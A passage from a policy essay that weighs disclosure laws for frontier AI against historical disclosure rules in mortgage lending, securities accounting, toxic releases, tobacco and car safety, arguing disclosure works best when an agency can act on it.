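The mortgage law began in 1975 as a very weak rule that passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45. Banks had to report only the number and value of their loans in each neighbourhood, but community groups used even that to document where banks weren't lending. In 1977 Congress required banks to serve the areas where they operated, and gave regulators a reason to examine their lending records before approving mergers. In 1989 it made lenders report the race, sex and income of applicants, including those they turned down.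 Union members, by contrast, had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for reports that typically ran to more than a hundred pages, and few did so.

Disclosure rules for frontier AI have some support of both kinds. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed stronger disclosure laws, partly, like the food companies, to avoid a different rule in every state. Groups such as Encode and The Midas Project read the documents and complain when something is missing, but they are small, and no regulator has yet issued a public finding in response to their complaints. They are closer to the mortgage campaigners of 1975 than to the pension funds and stock exchanges that defend financial reporting.

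Even with strong support, a standard can take decades to produce. In 1934 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission the power to set uniform accounting rules, but companies didn't have to say which accounting methods they used until 1963. An authoritative standards board replaced the profession's old one only after a stock market slump in 1969 and 1970. Investors had disclosure without a common standard for about 40 years. Much of the later improvement also followed a scandal or a crash.

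### Disclosure in place of regulation

A disclosure law can also improve and still do harm by replacing something better. Pozen, in *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, argues that this has become common in the United States. Reformers in the early twentieth century, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, wanted companies to disclose more but were also willing to regulate them directly where disclosure wasn't enough. From the 1980s, politicians increasingly chose disclosure because it interfered less with the market. Pozen concludes that in consumer protection, disclosure has evolved into "a stock substitute for more robust and direct regulation".

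Campaign finance is Pozen's clearest example of how disclosure can replace stricter rules. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld rules that made political donors disclose their contributions, but struck down limits on independent spending. Courts later removed more of the limits and pointed to disclosure as the less restrictive remedy. He notes that no evidence showed that such disclosure reduces corruption, but its existence made the other rules easier to attack.

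Pozen also cites a 2000 government report on home loans, which found that written disclosures did little for low-income borrowers, most of whom couldn't understand the terms or find another loan. The disclosures also gave predatory lenders some protection when there might have been fraud. A frontier developer could similarly use a published safety framework as evidence in court that it had warned everyone.

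The Toxics Release Inventory is a partial exception, as Pozen acknowledges. The inventory did not stop Congress from setting binding limits in 1990, and its totals seem to have helped. It was probably an exception because the EPA already had legal powers over air pollution and a history of using them, so new evidence went to an agency that could act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports, has no power to set safety standards for models.

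Opponents of regulation may also fight disclosure rules that replace direct ones. Pozen describes business groups that encouraged disclosure as the lighter option, then challenged it in court as compelled speech. If legislators gave up stricter AI rules in exchange for disclosure, and courts then accepted that argument against the disclosure laws, the public could end up with neither.

### The California report's historical examples

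The experts who advised California to begin with disclosure drew on several other industries, including two in which companies hid what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line to head off stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill. Oil companies also knew about climate change early. A report commissioned by their trade association in 1968 linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps, and Exxon's scientists later forecast warming fairly accurately while the company stressed the uncertainty in public.

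The report's success stories, by contrast, involve binding requirements. Pesticide makers must submit safety studies to regulators, who can fine users for breaking the rules and reassess products as the science changes. Builders in California must follow detailed codes, down to the height of a stair. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and from 1968 the federal government required belts in all new cars. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

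These are all binding rules about products or conduct, and none of them relies mainly on disclosure. The cigarette label comes closest to a bare disclosure rule, and it had the worst results. The cases support using disclosure to obtain evidence that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but safety improved when somebody used such evidence to set a requirement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

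About 21,000 factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory in 1999, far more than the EPA could have watched closely, so it made sense to let neighbours and journalists help. The EU's code of practice was written for 5 to 15 developers, few enough that a regulator could put inspectors inside every one, as METR already has at Anthropic. Public disclosure is therefore less necessary as a substitute for inspection, and a government that relies on it does so by choice. Having so few companies also makes it easier for them to organise against rules they dislike.

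Timely disclosure matters even more for AI than for toxic releases, because AI models and the tests for them change quickly. The public saw each year's toxic release figures more than a year late, and AI figures that old would describe models no longer in use. AI reports also could not be compared across a decade as toxic release reports could, since a pound of lead was the same in 1999 as in 1988.

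Disclosure also needs people who can act on it. *Sunlight Solution*, The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, lists the book's conditions for transparency to work, including the potential for agreed measures of performance and users who are willing and able to make better choices. Frontier AI doesn't yet have agreed measures. Shoppers can avoid a fatty food and investors can sell a share, but choosing a different chatbot doesn't protect anyone from an AI-assisted biological attack. Bommasani and colleagues similarly contrast seat belts, which protect the wearer, with AI's effects on society as a whole, which nobody can opt out of. AI disclosures are therefore useful mostly to officials, auditors and other developers.

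The hardest difference to overcome is that disclosure laws in other fields were passed or strengthened after people had been hurt or ruined. Congress started the Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal, tightened financial reporting after Enron collapsed, and made supplement companies report serious harms after the deaths linked to ephedra. Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent disasters that could kill thousands of people or put a system beyond human control, so waiting for one to create the political will for better laws would defeat their purpose. Lawmakers need warnings that do little harm, and the Hugging Face attack was one, but five months later neither California nor Congress appears to have changed the law in response.
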